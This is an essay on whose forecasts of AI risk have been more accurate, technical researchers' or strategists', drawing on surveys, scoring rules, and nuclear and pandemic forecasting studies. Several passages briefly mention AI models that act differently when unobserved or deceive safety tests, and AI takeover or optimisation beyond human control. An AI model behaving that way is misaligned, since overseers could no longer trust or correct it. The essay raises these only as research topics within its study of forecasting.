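# Technical researchers and strategists as judges of AI risk: whose forecasts have been better, and how to combine them

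## The groups, the questions and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI risk are probabilities that people give to future events, from a program passing a particular test next year to the extinction of humanity. Most informed forecasts come from technical researchers, who build or study AI systems, and strategists, who analyse where the technology is leading and what governments and companies should do about it. Forecasts differ both between these groups and within them.

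The disagreement matters to anyone who has to act on the forecasts. An official deciding how strictly to regulate AI developers may ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the median answer in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, was 0.38% among superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk generally. The highest figure is more than twelve times the lowest. The samples were also small, with 15 people in the last group, and the 95% confidence interval around the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%. The official could combine the figures into one, but she would need a reason for the weight she gives each group.

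### Who the forecasters are

A technical researcher builds or studies AI systems, which includes technical work on making them safe. A typical one trains language models at a company and runs experiments to see which changes improve them. Another might test whether a trained model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.

Strategists analyse where AI is leading and what to do about it. Their work includes governance, forecasting and the study of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A typical strategist works at a think tank and writes about how states could verify an agreement to limit the training of large models.

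Some well-known people are both technical researchers and strategists. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later chaired the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of AI risks written for governments. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on human preferences and has published his own probabilities of an AI takeover. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, has commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores and written about how they turned out. Anyone comparing the two groups has to assign such people to one of them by some rule or leave them out, and in a small sample that choice could change the result.

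Superforecasters belong to neither group, but most studies of AI forecasts use them as the comparison, so there is little direct evidence comparing technical researchers with strategists. Their record is mostly on short-range geopolitical questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, describes it as accuracy "over short time horizons". *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on training AI systems to forecast, notes that the criteria for the label vary from study to study, and that recent work uses "superforecaster-level" for the combined forecast of a panel of experts. A combined forecast is usually more accurate than the typical contributor's own forecast, so a study that compared individual researchers with a pooled panel would give the panel a built-in advantage.

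### The labels that studies use

Few studies sort people into technical researchers and strategists. The table matches the usual labels to the nearest group.

| Label in the study | Nearest group | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Published machine-learning authors | Technical researchers | Covers every subfield, including many remote from large models; misses company staff who do not publish |
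| AI safety researchers | Mostly technical researchers | Some studies put governance researchers under the same heading |
| Governance researchers | Strategists | Some do partly technical work, such as designing tests of models |
| Existential-risk specialists | Strategists | Some know pandemics or nuclear war better than AI; some do technical safety work |
| Domain experts | Either group | Across a whole study, many come from fields other than AI |

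"Technical researcher" is the clearest label because a publication record is easy to check. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed research in leading AI venues in the previous year. But a publication record doesn't show whether someone can forecast AI progress well. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than AI forecasting, and say they may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape progress.

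Safety researchers are harder to classify as technical researchers or strategists. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* contacted 135 "prominent AI safety and governance researchers" in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Its list of organisations included both the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a largely technical group at Berkeley, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. An average over all 75 replies combines the two groups, so it can't show what either one thinks separately.

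"Expert" and "specialist" are broader still. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares "specialists" with "generalists", and the specialists in the 2022 tournament included people who study nuclear weapons and biological threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists (see the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Many of the economists fit neither definition given above. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the panel has the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly, so analysts can follow how each person's views change, which a single survey doesn't allow.

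### Three kinds of question

Near-term capability questions are about whether an AI system will reach a stated level of performance by a stated date. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once the date arrives, scorers can usually look up the answer. Loose wording can make even these questions hard to score. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can be feasible in this sense before anyone has done it, so a judge has to decide whether a laboratory could have.

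Timeline questions concern when AI will match or surpass people at most or all work, and the forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation. The combined forecast of the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of the former by 2047 and of the latter only by 2116, though the two definitions sound nearly equivalent. A forecaster could therefore look right under one wording and badly wrong under the other. Even with an agreed wording, someone must decide whether the definition has been met. One question in the 2022 tournament is settled by whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence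 exists, which makes it answerable but dependent on one man's opinion.

Catastrophe questions ask for the probability that AI causes a disaster on the largest scale, often by 2100. The events differ between studies more than is apparent from the headline numbers. The tournament figures quoted above are for extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which covers more outcomes than extinction alone. All their respondents also answered a question that had no date for the outcome and required them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point.

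Two people with the same views can appear to disagree if one gives the probability of catastrophe conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving and the other gives the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The conditional probability has to be converted before the two are compared. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give a 5% chance of catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence arrives, and a 60% chance that it arrives by 2100. If the danger comes only from such machines and is the same whenever they arrive, the implied probability of catastrophe by 2100 is at most 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%.

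Researchers have scored few forecasts beyond the near term. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. All 38 were short-term, and together they covered AI, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. An accuracy figure for "domain experts" over the whole set therefore partly reflects how well energy and weapons specialists did. The next batch resolves in 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Researchers can rigorously score questions that resolve quickly, but those questions may have little bearing on the long-run danger, and the most relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

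### Calibration, discrimination and two scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 20% of the events given a 20% chance should happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell likely from unlikely events.

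Two common scores reward both qualities at once. For N resolved questions, let p be the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The log score uses only q, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. So q equals p if the event happened and 1 − p if it did not:

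Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln q

Lower is better for both scores. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693. Conventions differ, so scores from different publications can't always be compared directly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the Brier score, and they leave the minus sign off the log score, so higher is better.

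Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a person who believes p but states s expects a penalty of p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s². The slope of that expression in s is 2(s − p), which is zero only when s = p, so stating any other probability raises the expected penalty.

An invented example shows how calibration and discrimination can come apart. Ana and Ben forecast the same five events, of which two happen.

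| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ana's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 3 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 4 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.24** | | **0.17** |

Ana is perfectly calibrated on this set because she said 40% five times and 40% of the events happened. Ben is overconfident, since only two of the three events he gave 90% happened. He still has better Brier and log scores (his log score is 0.545 against her 0.673) because he gave higher probabilities, on average, to the events that happened, while she gave all five the same probability.

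The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score equals calibration error minus discrimination, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happen. That term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both people. Ana's other two terms are zero, so her score is 0.24. Ben's calibration error adds 0.037 and his discrimination subtracts 0.107, so his score is 0.17.

If Ben had said 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, the two scores would have ranked the pair differently. His Brier score would be 0.196, still better than Ana's. His log score would be 0.929, much worse than hers, and nearly all of it would come from the one event he called almost certain that didn't happen. Five questions also give little evidence of either forecaster's skill. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to three independent events will see at least one of them fail to happen about 27% of the time,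 so Ben's apparent overconfidence may be bad luck.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an automated forecasting system, gives Brier scores for human panels on ForecastBench, a set of real-world forecasting questions. The median forecast scored 0.111 for superforecasters, with about eight answering each question, and 0.145 for the general public, with about 49. Superforecasters are selected for accuracy, yet their advantage was only about 0.03. The gap between two well-informed groups could easily be smaller, and detecting it would take many questions.

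The choice of scoring rule matters a lot for very small probabilities. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% receive almost the same Brier penalty, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend log-based scoring for existential risk for this reason. Under log scoring, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, which no later forecasts can offset.

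Some scholars would penalise underestimates of catastrophe more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger and colleagues reject this because it would reward forecasters for reporting higher probabilities than they believe, and because policymakers can allow for the higher stakes themselves once they have an honest probability. Their approach seems better for the official in the opening example, who can add caution to an honest figure but cannot easily remove it from an inflated one.

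### What a single quiet century can show

One rare event provides little information for scoring forecasters, whatever the scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, another gives 1%, and an observer initially thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the century ends without a catastrophe, the first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, a ratio of 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1. The observer's confidence in the 1% forecaster should rise from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%.

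A few years provide far less evidence. If both forecasters spread the risk evenly over 75 years, five years without a catastrophe give a ratio of 1.1 to the power 5/75, about 1.006, which moves the observer's confidence to 50.2%. If both expect most of the danger to come later, once machines surpass people, the early years provide even less.

If the century passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who put the chance of one at 1% will score better than a forecaster who put it at 10%, with a Brier penalty of 0.0001 against 0.01. This is very weak evidence for the lower forecast, because the 10% forecaster also thought a century without a catastrophe was nine times as likely as one with it. The evidence would favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1 only after 32 independent events with the same pair of forecasts had all failed to happen. A catastrophe would favour the 10% forecast by 10 to 1,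 but if it caused human extinction, the forecasts could never be scored.

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a partial way round the wait for outcomes. Organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median judgement. Feedback arrives within days, even on a question about 2100. They treat the result as a "silver-standard" measure, to be trusted only where it is also validated against real outcomes, for instance by predicting objective indicators. This caution is necessary because the method measures agreement among skilled forecasters, so two teams that underestimate a danger in the same way will both score well.

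## Why either group might judge better, and what research outside AI shows

The most important forecasts about AI risk may not be scored for decades, so people who trust one group over the other usually argue from what its members know and how they spend their working time. Research on forecasting in politics, war and public health can help test those arguments, but only indirectly, because nearly all of it compares specialists with generalists rather than technical researchers with strategists.

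### The case for technical researchers

People who build AI systems know how they work. Someone who trains language models has a good idea which past improvements came from more computing power and which from better data, and can estimate how much further each could go. An outsider who sees only the published scores has to guess. This knowledge should help most with near-term capability questions, because the answers depend mainly on engineering. It should help less with distant dates, because the methods may change, and even less with predicting whether governments will restrict a technology or companies will deploy it carelessly. Developers also don't know everything a modern system will do, because they train it instead of writing out its behaviour line by line.

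Some technical researchers also see results before anyone else. A researcher who knows in March what her company will release in September has a large advantage on a question that closes in December, but almost none on a question about 2100, because everyone will have seen the release long before then. Only a minority of the people counted as AI experts in surveys have this early access, since most people who publish conference papers don't work at the few companies that train the largest models.

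Technical researchers are also well placed to notice false assumptions. If a strategist extrapolates a rising line of test scores, a researcher may know that the test questions have leaked into the training data, so that part of the rise is memorisation. But deep knowledge of current methods can also produce false assumptions. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Dafoe and Russell picked the story because the expert was wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often experts make this mistake.

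All three premises are about knowledge of AI, but a forecaster also has to turn that knowledge into a probability. Research trains people to find out why something works, which is a different skill from judging how likely an event is.

### The case for strategists

Some strategists work on little besides the arrival of human-level AI, whereas a machine-learning researcher may think about it for only a few minutes while filling in a survey. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and for full automation of labour is consistent with respondents having given the question little thought, though Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves, but a group with settled views would probably not have given such different forecasts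 when the wording changed.

However, time spent on a question improves judgement only if people find out when they are wrong. A strategist can refine an argument about 2050 for ten years without learning that it contains a mistake. People who already think the danger is large are also more likely to become strategists.

Strategists consider politics and economics as well as engineering. A catastrophe would depend on what companies deploy and how governments respond, so a forecast that covers only the technology leaves out much of the problem. But strategists may not be able to predict political events, which are notoriously hard to forecast, and they may know the engineering only secondhand.

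The remaining premise is that strategists practise giving probabilities. There is good evidence that forecasting is a skill. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 geopolitical events over two years, and found that individual skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". However, those forecasts were about events close enough to be scored. A strategist who publishes probabilities for 2070 gets practice in stating them but no feedback on their accuracy. Many strategists, such as lawyers who draft AI regulations, rarely give probabilities, and technical researchers can also take up the habit.

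Neither group gets quick feedback on long-range questions, such as what will happen by 2060, though a technical researcher may learn within days whether a change in training improved a model, and a strategist may learn within months whether a legislature passed a bill. Old long-range forecasts are not much help either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on AI risk, notes that they were often too imprecise to assess, and that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer be reliable or available.

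### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

In 2016 people argued publicly about whose opinion on AI risk counts. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to press coverage of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Etzioni argued in MIT Technology Review that few of "the people who should really know" considered AI a threat to humanity.

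Etzioni's evidence was a one-question survey. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent it to 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of significant work, and that 80 replied. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that these experts didn't see a threat.

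Dafoe and Russell replied that he had asked about a date and drawn a conclusion about danger. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore a catastrophic climate risk because it is decades away. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was publicly worried about the risk. Bostrom also thought late dates were more likely than earlier surveys suggested. He had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level machine intelligence as well as its date, and more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

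Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's survey can't show how dangerous its respondents thought AI was. But their own figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it combines "on balance bad" outcomes with existential catastrophes, so it would include a respondent who expected AI to be only moderately harmful. Also, only a minority of the 100 people asked replied.

Technical researchers were on both sides of the quarrel. Etzioni was one, and so was Russell, who argued against him with Dafoe, a political scientist who studied AI policy. Both sides treated leading AI researchers' opinions as the ones that counted, but disagreed about what those opinions were. But Dafoe and Russell's main objection didn't depend on any survey. They said the risk came from deploying an optimisation process that was more intelligent than the humans who set its objectives and might have unpredictable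 and irreversible effects. A reader can assess that argument without knowing how many eminent people accept it, though assessing it well takes some technical knowledge.

Etzioni answered that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and that on the remaining differences "time will tell". According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's notes on a later article of his, his warning signs of approaching general AI included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that formulate their own learning problems. Observers can check signs like these, but they concern when general AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous.

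### Karnofsky's argument that the experts do not exist

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that no established field covers the forecasting of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. *AI Timelines* lists the topics that a forecast has to cover, including how AI models compare with animal brains, how the cost of training changes, what causes explosive economic growth and how past predictions about AI turned out. These topics belong to neuroscience, engineering, economics and history, and no job or degree covers them all.

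He rejected relying on AI researchers alone. He wrote that asking people who build ever more powerful models when transformative AI will arrive is like asking solar or oil companies to forecast carbon emissions and climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different activity from building. He thought the task was more like forecasting an election than doing academic political science, because a forecaster has to combine many kinds of evidence into one number instead of explaining how something works.

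The argument that nobody is an expert on the whole question weakens technical researchers' claim to special authority, and it also weakens that of strategists such as Karnofsky. He accepted that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he argued that waiting for a mature field could take longer than the world had, and that publishing the arguments was the best way to attract critics who could find the flaws. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned outside reviews from machine-learning researchers, who read the report on computing needs, and economists, who read the one on growth. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical review of his post, concluded that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the technical reports behind it. Such reviews can catch errors within each report's subject, but they can't show that Karnofsky combined the subjects correctly.

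Whose judgment Karnofsky relied on made little difference to his dates. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He summarized the survey of AI researchers then available as giving about 20%, 50% and 70% for human-level machine intelligence by the same years. His description of the field is also somewhat out of date, since the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now repeatedly surveys a mixed group of specialists, but there is still no qualification that identifies the people who are good at the whole question.

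### Political experts, social scientists and simple rules

The best-known evidence against trusting experts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock, a psychologist, recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. From the late 1980s to 2003 they gave more than 80,000 probabilities for outcomes such as changes of leadership and economic growth, mostly one to five years ahead. Each forecaster answered questions both inside and outside their speciality, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-informed people from other fields. He also compared both groups with simple rules, such as predicting that events would keep happening at their past rate.

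Specialists had trouble beating experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating the past-rate rule on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. How people thought mattered more than what they specialised in, and those who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory to everything. In a later paper, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject journalists' common summary of the book, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

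Social scientists did little better in a more recent test. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave teams of researchers historical data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States. In the first round, 86 teams forecast each month of the coming year, and 120 teams took part in a second round six months later. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical mean, or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. The more accurate teams tended to have expertise in the subject, include several disciplines and use simple models based on past data.

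Both studies are relevant to the claim that strategists gain from considering politics and economics. Those subjects are relevant to AI risk, but people who study them for a living have often been unable to predict them better than a simple rule. The studies provide little evidence about superforecasters, because the comparison groups, experts from other fields and members of the public, were not selected for accuracy.

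### Intelligence analysts and the "30%" claim

A popular claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. The claim comes from a four-year tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In the third year, tournament manager Seth Goldstein and his colleagues compared the project's forecasts with those of an internal prediction market, where analysts traded on whether events would happen and the price served as the group's probability. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler, of the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014.

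In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022) point out that this figure comes from an algorithm that pooled many volunteers' forecasts, so it doesn't compare superforecasters with specialists. The algorithm gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. The analysts' market did neither and apparently had little trading. When the project's own volunteers forecast through a market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs, and a simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the 34.7% therefore seems to come from the method of combining forecasts.

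The review originally credited the result to superforecasters, but it was corrected after readers objected that the algorithm had used thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler agree that no data compare the two groups directly, but they point out that a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the same algorithm the following year. This indirect comparison suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, but it assumes that the result carries over from one year's questions to another's.

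It's also unclear whether the analysts were specialists on the questions they answered. One reader of Leech and Yagudin's review noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble during a coffee break. The same reader cited experiments in which people gave secret information more weight than public information because they assumed it was better. Technical researchers may likewise trust unpublished results too much, though seeing them can help.

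Other evidence on analysts is more favourable. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and scored the 2,013 that used phrases such as "likely", after converting the phrases into numbers. The forecasts were well calibrated and separated likely from unlikely events well, though they were underconfident. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared 41 intelligence reports with the analysts' market and found the market more accurate. But five readers had to guess what probabilities the reports implied, after stating their own. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of those they attributed to the reports, so the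 study's result may reflect the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with specialists and found very few. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. The review took about two weeks of one person's time, so it may have missed some work. But Leech and Yagudin know the subject and took superforecasting seriously, and they found no solid basis for saying that superforecasters generally beat specialists.

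### Twenty-five years of nuclear and border forecasts

The longest test of specialists comes from two small surveys that Tetlock ran in 1988 and 1997 alongside his main study, and that he and colleagues scored in 2022. Participants gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether the borders of various states would change through secession, force or negotiation. The 1988 survey had 13 participants, including 4 proliferation specialists. The 1997 survey had 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and 9 in borders or secession. The others were well-educated generalists who had not been selected for forecasting skill.

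The Brier scores below are averages over all three periods. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect forecaster would score 1. The discrimination figures come from a follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024).

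| | Proliferation specialists | Others on proliferation | Border specialists | Others on borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Discrimination, 5 years ahead | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.86 | about 0.86 |
| Discrimination, 25 years ahead | 0.97 | 0.89 | about 0.75 | about 0.75 |

Proliferation specialists forecast more accurately than the generalists, and their advantage grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. They also beat a rule that was given the actual rate of proliferation in advance. Border specialists had no advantage over the generalists, and both groups' accuracy fell faster over time on border questions than on proliferation questions.

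Tetlock and colleagues found that proliferation specialists overestimated the risk on average, but by less than generalists did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that specialists would exaggerate the importance of their own subject because their careers depend on it. Critics of strategists sometimes make a similar assumption.

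The result depends on few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries in the set to become declared nuclear powers. The specialists' average 25-year forecasts for the three were between 71% and 75%, compared with 51% to 54% for the generalists. These countries account for about three-quarters of the specialists' advantage, measured by the squared errors of each group's average 25-year forecasts. Participants also had only about a minute for each country and had to round every probability to the nearest 10%, and the questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Tetlock and colleagues themselves describe the evidence as wobbly.

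The specialists seem to have done well because they considered politics as well as engineering. In a comment on the study, the political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that generalists reasoned from a simple theory in which threatened states build the bomb if they can. The 25-year forecasts partly fit this explanation. Generalists gave Japan and South Korea a 10% chance each of getting the bomb and specialists gave them 5%, although both countries clearly had the technical capacity. The 1988 survey defined specialists as people who had spent a good part of their careers studying nuclear weapon systems, nuclear strategy or proliferation. They were closer to strategists than to the engineers who build reactors, and the finding partly supports the strategists' claim that breadth helps.

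The 1997 participants also forecast nuclear war, the closest event in this literature to an AI catastrophe. Proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while generalists put it at 13% and 18%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. If war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. At 100 years the two groups nearly agreed, at 40% and 42%. General outlook predicted the long-range answers better than expertise did. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of war within a century than those who thought it robust (the correlation was 0.77 in absolute value).

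### Forecasts of COVID-19

Specialists had a clearer advantage in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to predict four numbers for the end of the year. The experts were mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers, with some clinicians and epidemiologists. Because some laypeople had trouble with the instructions, the main comparison used the quarter of them who scored highest on a numeracy test.

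| Quantity by the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | All laypeople's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts were closest on every question. Their advantage was large on infections and fatality rates, where the answer depended on technical knowledge that few laypeople had. It was small on the number of deaths, which also depended on lockdowns and public behaviour. On that question, the difference in relative error between experts and numerate laypeople wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, technical researchers may be much better at judging what an AI model will be able to do, but only slightly better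 at judging the harm that follows.

The experts were still badly overconfident. For each of four questions, participants gave a range that should have had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so about three of their four ranges should have contained it. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 for the numerate laypeople. The experts had volunteered through social media, and three of the four outcomes were estimates that relied on one research group's model. The study also compared experts with laypeople, and experts who beat the public could still lose to superforecasters.

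Similarly, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a UK survey from March 2020, found that healthcare workers made better predictions than other people but still greatly underestimated what was coming. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reviews three studies that compared people with mathematical models. People tended to predict cases better than the models in all three studies, but the models' combined forecast predicted deaths better in the two on COVID-19. These results held when the analysis included only forecasters who called themselves experts.

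### When specialists have an advantage

The political scientist Daniel Treisman proposed an explanation of the nuclear and border results that fits much of the other evidence. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise it, expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs particular materials, skills and political motives to build a bomb, and specialists know what these are. Borders change for too many different reasons for specialists to learn a regular pattern. Epidemiologists can likewise estimate a fatality rate from early data, while laypeople have little basis for a guess.

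Near-term AI capabilities meet this condition fairly well. Performance has tended to improve as developers use more computing power and data, and technical researchers know better than most people where this pattern is likely to hold. They also find out within months whether they were right. Leech and Yagudin thought machine learning might be a field where expertise improves forecasts, and suggested looking for competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting, though they gave this only a 40% chance. Strategists who follow test results closely could share much of the advantage. The scored forecasts test whether specialists have done better on AI questions.

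Timeline questions only partly meet the condition. How quickly a given amount of computing power improves a model is a technical question with some regularity. How much companies will spend, and whether governments will let them, is closer to the subjects that Tetlock's and Grossmann's experts struggled with. A technical researcher could therefore be right about the effect of computing power and still get the date badly wrong by misjudging spending or regulation.

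Questions about AI catastrophe hardly meet this standard. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have no past cases from which to learn what causes one and no feedback on their judgments. The possible routes to catastrophe are also as varied as the causes of border changes. The nuclear war forecasts suggest that on such questions people's general outlook may shape their answers more than their expertise does. Specialist knowledge can still improve parts of the forecast. For example, technical researchers are better placed to judge whether a proposed safety test would detect a deceptive model, and strategists are better placed to judge whether rival states would keep to an agreement.

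Most of the studies also compared specialists with weak forecasters. The generalists in the nuclear study were educated people with no forecasting record, and the laypeople in the pandemic study were members of the public. AI studies usually compare specialists with superforecasters, who are much harder to beat. An advantage as large as the one specialists had in the nuclear study could shrink or disappear against superforecasters.

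## What surveys of each group report

Most surveys about AI risk cover only one group, or mix technical researchers and strategists without recording who belongs to which. One exception is a small survey from May 2021, in which Rob Bensinger asked respondents what kind of work they did as well as how much danger they saw from AI. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI.

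### A survey that asked people what they worked on

Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports a survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 answered. He sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute passed it on to colleagues. Respondents could tick boxes for technical safety research, governance or strategy research, or both.

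Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". In the first question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the second, it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

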